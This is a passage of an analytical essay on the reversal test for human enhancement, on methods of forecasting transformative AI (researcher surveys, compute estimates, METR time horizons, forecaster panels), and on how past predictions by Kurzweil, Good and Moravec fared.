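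Bostrom and Ord suspect that many people oppose enhancement because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable supplies than others. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable supplies, 60.2 percent chose their current service, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with unreliable supplies, 58.3 percent chose their current service, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

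Their test for this bias works as follows when the proposal is to raise average intelligence a little, by a safe and affordable method:

1. A critic says that the overall consequences of raising it would be bad.
2. Ask the critic whether lowering it by the same amount would be good.
3. If the critic says that lowering it would also be bad, the critic must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse.
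4. Few points on a long scale are local optima, so the critic has to explain why the present level happens to be one.
5. If the critic has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

A simple calculation shows how much the test depends on its fourth step. Suppose that the consequences are best at some average IQ between 70 and 170, with every value equally likely, and get worse at the same steady rate on both sides of it. A change of 5 points makes things worse in both directions only if the best value is within 2.5 points of the current average of 100, which has a 5 percent chance. For a change of 40 points, the best value only has to be within 20 points of 100, which has a 40 percent chance. This is why Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for large changes.

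They consider four explanations a critic might offer. One is that evolution might have set intelligence at the best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. But food is now plentiful enough to feed a larger brain, caesarean sections have relaxed the limit on babies' head size, and evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which often differs from what makes life go well.

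A critic might instead point to the costs of the transition, such as rewriting school curricula. Bostrom and Ord answer that these costs arise once, while the benefits continue. A critic might also fear unknown risks. Bostrom and Ord reply that cleverer people could also prevent disasters such as pandemics. This is their weakest answer, because cleverer people could also engineer a worse virus, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

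The last explanation is that morality requires people to help those who exist, or will exist anyway, and not to create better-off people in their place. But existing people would benefit from a more capable younger generation, and almost everyone would think it harmful to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs more fully. They imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and nearly everyone would agree to use it. Years later the poison disappears, and people start to become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Almost nobody would put poison back into the water to prevent this. The outcome is the same as if people had used the therapy with no accident, so Bostrom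 and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using it even without one.

The example is effective, but poisoning a city is terrible whatever its effect on the average IQ, and some of the reluctance to do it must come from that. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the cases may differ in such ways and restrict their conclusion to consequences, but readers' intuitions about the poison probably don't depend on consequences alone.

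The test is useful. The US President's Council on Bioethics, whose members included Fukuyama and Sandel, worried in *Beyond Therapy* that much longer lives might be worth less, but said that it would not favour shorter lives either. Bostrom and Ord reasonably ask why the present lifespan should be the right one.

The test moves the burden of proof to critics of enhancement, but it does not show that enhancement is good, and critics can sometimes meet that burden. Bostrom and Ord agree that making everybody four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Sandel may pass the test too, since he apparently thinks that parents should have less control over their children's traits. The test considers only consequences, so it does not address objections about rights and duties. It also assumes that a safe and affordable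 method exists, and there is not yet one that would raise intelligence much.

Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that critics can meet its burden of proof in a way the two failed to recognise. Critics could also draw on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of conservatism. Cohen held that people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better, as they might keep an old college building. A critic who values present human nature in that way does not have to claim that it is optimal, so the third step fails. Cohen's principle is plausible for small improvements but much harder to defend for large ones, such as preventing dementia.

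### Unequal access

Some critics object that only the rich could afford enhancement, and others that it would be pointless if everyone could. Bostrom and Ord quote the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asked what the status of Eton and Oxford would be if everybody could go there. The second objection applies to height, which brings social advantages mainly to people who are taller than others. It applies only partly to intelligence, because some of the benefits of intelligence, such as new vaccines, don't depend on being cleverer than other people.

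The objection that enhancement would favor the rich is more serious. Herasight charges up to $50,000 for IQ predictions on embryos, more than most families can afford, and parents could pass a genetic advantage to later generations along with their wealth. Bostrom and Ord apply their test again by asking whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. Few people would say yes. A critic could answer that the harm of inequality grows sharply once the gap is wide enough, but would then have to explain why today's gap is just below that point.

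Bostrom and Ord note that their test fails here for a person of average welfare, because changing that person's welfare in either direction increases inequality, so equality is already at a local optimum. Their other examples are easier to accept. In the past only elites could read, and it would not have been better if nobody had learned until everyone could.

Governments, though, spread literacy to everyone by building schools and making children attend them. The history of reading therefore supports public funding of useful enhancements at least as well as it supports leaving them to the market. Bostrom and Ord themselves suggest that public health care could offer enhancements at an affordable price. A ban would be a poor way to protect equality if rich parents could travel to a clinic abroad.

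### Enhancement without a singularity, and the reverse

A person can want gradual enhancement and reject the singularity, either as a forecast or as a goal. In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, Max More preferred to think of a "surge" of progress into a posthuman era, without a sudden break that nobody could see past. Yudkowsky thinks the singularity could well happen and wants governments to prevent it, but he regards making humans more intelligent as one of the more hopeful alternatives.

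Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, expected machines to overtake people and disliked the idea of people merging with them. He wrote in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that computers might be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He feared that intelligent robots would replace humanity, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. He also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be human.

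Only some of the moral objections to enhancing people also apply to the singularity. Habermas and Sandel are concerned with what parents owe their children, so their arguments have little bearing on machines that design other machines. Fukuyama's worry about equal rights does apply, because a superintelligent machine could claim a higher status than people even if no human had changed.

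## Methods of dating transformative change

How soon these disputes become practical depends on when machines can do most of what people do, or can build better machines without human help. Kurzweil estimated the date by extrapolating the trend in the price of computing. Other forecasters survey AI researchers, estimate how much computing human-level AI would take, extrapolate from measurements of what AI can do, model the effect of AI on its own development, or question panels of skilled forecasters. Their current estimates range from 2027 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from defining the event differently.

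### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the second and third rounds. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to answer. The group also paid respondents. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, replied.

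Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which Grace and colleagues call high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the averaged curve reached 50 percent.

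Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. An average also combines each respondent's own uncertainty with disagreement between respondents. The 2023 average was a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, which could mean that everyone thought it 10 percent likely, or that a tenth of the respondents were certain and the rest ruled it out. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has separated the two in its own panel of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounted for about half of the variation.

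| Survey | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap in the last column should be close to zero. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that, before they answered, people asked the occupations question had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job would probably lead them to give a later date.

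The form in which respondents answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first group estimated a 50 percent chance of machines doing all tasks within 17 years, and the second group estimated the same chance within 34 years.

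The long-range dates also moved more than the short-range ones. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for all tasks moved by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. A year of surprising progress evidently changed researchers' general impression of the field much more than their estimates for particular skills. The surveys are good evidence that researchers now expect these milestones sooner, but the exact years are not very informative.

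Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the newest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the venues the group sampled from. A larger problem is that the answers predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

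AI Impacts also asked whether an intelligence explosion would follow. In one version of the question, respondents judged how likely it was that an argument was correct that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years once AI did nearly all research and development. The median answer in both 2016 and 2023 was "even chance" (41 to 60 percent). Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, writes that 53 percent of the 2023 respondents thought it at least 50 percent likely. That figure seems to include everyone who chose the middle band, some of whom may have meant as little as 41 percent.

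| Median answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | even chance | even chance |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their predicted date for human-level machines 14 years earlier, but their views on what would happen next barely changed. The typical respondent considered an intelligence explosion a serious possibility but did not expect superintelligence within two years of human-level machines.

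### How much computing AI would need

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report used biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The estimates ranged from the computing that a human brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations, to all the computing done by our ancestors' nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed that developers would train a neural network roughly comparable to the brain. She then projected when somebody could afford the training, given cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets. Her median date was about 2050.

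The method improves on Kurzweil's because it counts the computing needed to train a system as well as to run it. But the highest estimate is 10^17 times the lowest, a gap of about 56 doublings. Closing that gap would take 56 years if the affordable amount of effective computing doubles every year, and 28 if it doubles every six months. The evidence about brains therefore does little to narrow the date, which depends mostly on the weights the forecaster gives to the estimates. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the computing used by evolution is almost no guide to how much a quite different method would need. The low estimate has already failed as a prediction, since training runs passed it years ago without transforming the world.

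In 2022, Cotra cut her median forecast to about 2040, partly because progress had been faster than expected. Another reason was that she had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate AI research, because she thought the rest would follow soon afterwards. Cotra has since joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In November 2026, she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also called for much more and much better evidence.

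Epoch AI used scaling laws instead of biology. These laws are measured relationships between the computing used to train a model and the model's performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default settings give a median of 2036 and a 70 percent chance by 2050. Those settings extend past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by early 2026 models based on computing generally gave central dates in the 2030s.

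### The length of tasks AI can complete

A more direct method is to measure what AI can do and extend the trend. METR times human experts on software tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the AI's success rate falls to a chosen level. This length is called the time horizon. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA* cites METR's original finding that the horizon doubled every seven months, and asks whether the pace might be faster.

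To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would count as the event in question. Then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, at an 80 percent success rate, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long. AI would reach that horizon after 9.3 doublings, which would take a little under five and a half years if each doubling took seven months.

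| Target horizon (80% success) | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2029 | December 2028 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2031 | August 2030 | June 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | September 2032 | May 2031 | December 2029 |

As with Kurzweil's price curve, the date depends more on the doubling time than on the target. Tripling the target from one year to three adds 11 months at the slowest pace shown, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 28 months to the date for one working year. This is a practical problem because forecasters often revise the doubling time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the group's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and its estimate of the horizon needed to automate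 programming from three years to one. According to the table, these changes together bring the date forward by up to two years.

The doubling time may also shrink as the horizon grows. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the last, AI reaches a horizon of one working year in March 2029 instead of August 2030. It is hard to tell from METR's data which case is right, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, count the disagreement over this as one of the method's two huge weaknesses. The other is that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

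The tests also differ from real work. Their tasks are well specified, and a program or a person can judge the result, while much of an engineer's job is finding out what the task is. Chan and colleagues note that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. They add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, and that systems that do well on tests do not always make people more productive.

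Forecasters can avoid choosing a horizon by extending other trends, though these have problems too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer to extend "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extends revenue. The leading AI companies' annual revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is nearly the size of the present world economy, so growth would have to slow before then unless AI had already transformed the economy. It is also unclear how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

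### From "AI 2027" to the forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became well known for "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. "AI 2027" describes month by month how AI systems might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027.

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and the year in its title was not the group's median. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, but his median had moved later, to 2028, and other members' medians were later still. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If someone gave 10 percent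 to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 10 percent to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years, the most likely year would be 2027 but the median would be 2029.

In December 2025 the group released a new model with later central dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributed the delay of about four years to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Within months the group was moving its dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

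The largest revision came in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The table gives their dates.

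| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending AI's recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
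| Keeping only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from the same company, Anthropic. Some also rely on employees' impressions of their own productivity, which Becker's trial with programmers showed can be badly wrong. If Anthropic's recent pace turned out to be luck, most of the dates would move later.

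The earliest date is also weak because it relies only on the model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 by November, which are few and unusual. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the fastest, gave that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. When an observation is that unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, and its later predictions are then doubtful too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Ord's warning about feedback models also applies, since the later part of such a curve depends heavily on the form of equation the modeller chose.

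Outsiders cannot check the main evidence, because Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report. Anthropic said the data were proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones, which also quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The report is still the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and much better than forecasters' earlier opinions. A year earlier, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute had questioned eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that these forecasters gave only an 8 to 20 percent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

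The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He adds that anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress should have revised their dates months earlier.

### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which closed in May 2026, the event to be forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that a qualifying system existed. To qualify, a system had to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It also had to be on sale and cost no more than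 five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. That date is earlier than an unconditional median would be, because a 50 percent chance within the 80 percent is only a 40 percent chance overall. The experts' conditional probability reached 75 percent in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50 percent in about 2057, if the medians can be combined in this way.

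Panels are useful because the same people answer repeatedly, explain their reasoning and can be scored later. Their weakness is caution about fast trends. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. When the survey opened, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that rate, 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027, while reaching it in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least a year and a half. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on a difficult programming test.

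The wording of a panel's questions can mislead readers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of their panel would judge that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, one of three offered. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first described as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose that scenario and still think it impossible. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the answers were not probabilities, and the institute corrected its wording.

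Forecast dates also depend on who joins the panel. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date for the first general AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI better than people at every cognitive task, among those who chose to take the group's survey. People who expect such AI soon are presumably more likely to respond.

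### Current dates and the events they refer to

Company leaders have mostly brought their dates forward too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his estimate that "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that he raised this to 65 percent in late November, after AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

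His co-founder Demis Hassabis applies a stricter standard, which includes the highest human creativity. He estimated five to ten years in December 2025 and two or three in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The table also includes forecasts by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and by the researcher Ege Erdil, from a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

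| Forecaster | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI outperforms 90% of professionals at non-physical work | median 2050, if before 2100 |
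| The same, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could build its own successor unaided | 60% by end of 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
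| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 |

Some of these differences would remain even if everybody agreed about the facts, because the forecasts are for different events. Legg, for example, forecasts two kinds of AGI years apart. A forecaster can also seem to have changed his mind when he has changed the event he is forecasting. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median appears to fall from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the first figure is for machines that match human intelligence and the second is for the "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome.

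Different definitions cannot explain the gap between the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The institute's experts give about a 20 percent chance that AI will beat 90 percent of professionals by 2039, although such a system is easier to build. That figure multiplies an 80 percent chance that the system comes this century by a 25 percent chance that, if it does, it comes by 2039. The institute's definition also includes conditions about price and agreement, which might delay the forecast date by a few years, but hardly by decades. The experts answered six months before METR's report, so some may since have changed their minds.

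Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development, but much less than the gap between 2027 and Erdil's median of 2040 suggests. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He and Lifland's group differ by a factor of two or three in the probability they gave to roughly the same event.

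People who agree on a definition can still disagree about the facts. In November 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil compared forecasts of when AI would be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts Hassabis's strict definition of AGI but does not expect AGI this decade. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. An October 2026 poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), gave 103 researchers the same definition of AGI, a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22 percent answered that it already existed, while 52 percent thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

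## How past predictions turned out

People have been predicting when thinking machines will arrive since the 1950s. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, but the predictions are hard to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts that could show how well people predict events ten or more years ahead. He learned little, mostly because the forecasters had rarely written predictions that later readers could score.

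To be graded, a forecast needs a clear event and a date. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988. Grading it requires deciding how accurate a reliable forecast is, and someone other than the forecaster should make that decision. It also helps if forecasters state their confidence, because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure but a very poor one for someone who claimed 90.

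A score also needs a baseline, since anyone can do well by predicting that computers will get faster. Most predictions about technology have no baseline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock created one by giving experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. A random guess is right a third of the time, so the experts could be compared with chance.

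### Kurzweil's 147 predictions for 2009

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counts 147 predictions for 2009 and grades 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that others often repeat this figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who called it "stunning".

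Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. He argues that the book made predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

Kurzweil defends his forecast of a 20-petaflop supercomputer (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009 in the same way. When one critic called it "laughably wrong", he replied that IBM would start up such a machine in 2012, which it did. The fastest computer at the end of 2009 had a peak speed of about 2.3 petaflops, so his forecast for that year was too high by a factor of almost nine. A three-year error is still respectable for a forecast made ten years ahead.

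The total also depends on who divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports Kurzweil's own earlier assessment of the same book, in which he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in all. A later outside assessment counted 172 predictions. In one passage, Kurzweil predicts that drivers will use intelligent roads for long-distance travel and that local roads will still be mostly conventional. This is false if counted as one prediction but half right if counted as two, although the correct half, about local roads, required no foresight.

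Alex Knapp regraded predictions from the book for *Forbes* and found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Its writer's favourite wrong prediction was that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, since 2009 was a year of deep recession. Kurzweil complains that critics pick out the failures, and mentions one who listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. This complaint is a good reason to grade the whole list, but it doesn't justify Kurzweil grading it himself. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines reports grading his own forecasts from the 1990s as 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct, nearly the same total as Kurzweil's.

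### How the wording decides the score

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings, and he counts this prediction as correct. His evidence includes music players pinned to blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. If carrying a computer in a pocket counts as embedding it in clothing, the prediction is true, but pocket calculators would have met that standard in the 1970s. If "embedded" means built in, a few such products existed in 2009, but they were not common.

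Kurzweil also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. This is true if phones, cameras and music players count as portable computers, and false if only laptops do. Kurzweil has the better case for the broader meaning, because the original passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions. Few cameras did either, but there might have been enough phones to make the prediction true without them.

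The third example is the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil calls it essentially correct. He imagines somebody at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a notebook computer and a printer, and counts more than one computer in many of these devices, with each core of a multi-core chip counted separately. A reader in 1999 would more likely have pictured a dozen separate devices, and in that sense the prediction was wrong.

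The charitable reading of each prediction was available only in hindsight. A jeweller who believed the first prediction in 1999 and stocked up on computerised earrings would have lost money.

### Independent grades for 2009 and 2019

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to remove this problem by recruiting volunteers to grade the predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and sent each volunteer a list in random order. The volunteers graded statements on a five-point scale from true to false, considering what a reader in 1999 would have understood and could have profited from. They were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or penalize trivial ones. Armstrong also gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true.

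In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong published the results of two groups' assessments of Kurzweil's predictions. Eighteen people offered to help in the first group, and nine of them returned 531 assessments. The second group made 204 through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the resulting percentages.

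| Predictions and graders | True or nearly true | Undecided or partly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers came largely from online forums about rationality and futurology, so they were probably not hostile to Kurzweil. The two groups' results for 2009 differed by 12 points, which shows how much still depends on judgement, but neither result was close to 86 percent. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that Kurzweil had predicted surprisingly well but graded himself very inaccurately, and they took his inaccurate grading as a reason to doubt his later predictions.

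It is hard to judge whether 42 percent is good without a baseline. One reader suggested a comparison with Joseph McMoneagle, a self-described psychic whose 1998 book predicted that an average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory. Typical machines had at least ten times as much by then. Extending the 1990s trend, as Kurzweil's method does, would have come much closer, so his method beats some alternatives.

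Kurzweil's worst failures for 2019 concerned virtual reality. All the graders agreed that people did not yet have fully convincing artificial touch, or phone calls in which a projected person could pass for one in the room. The volunteers gave the best mark to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. Another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020 that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps, for example, had become good only in the previous few years.

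### Good, Moravec and Vinge

I. J. Good revised his dates several times, as Muehlhauser (2016) found in a study of early AI forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

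All these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 claim is the hardest to call wrong, because "more probable than not" could mean a 51 percent chance, which leaves the event almost as likely not to happen. But between 1962 and 1970 Good moved his central date 16 years later, so the predicted wait grew by eight years.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast when computers would be powerful enough for a humanlike mind, though he is sometimes said to have predicted human-level AI itself by 2010. He estimated that such a mind needed 10 trillion operations a second. If the trend in computing costs continued, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for $5.2 million in 2003, and Sony's PlayStation 5 reached it for $499 in 2020. The hardware arrived seven and ten years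 early, but neither machine had a humanlike mind.

In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with minds comparable to a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. This was wrong. Shops sold robot vacuum cleaners by then, but these were small discs that did only one job. He also predicted a robot with human intellect by 2040, which is too early to judge.

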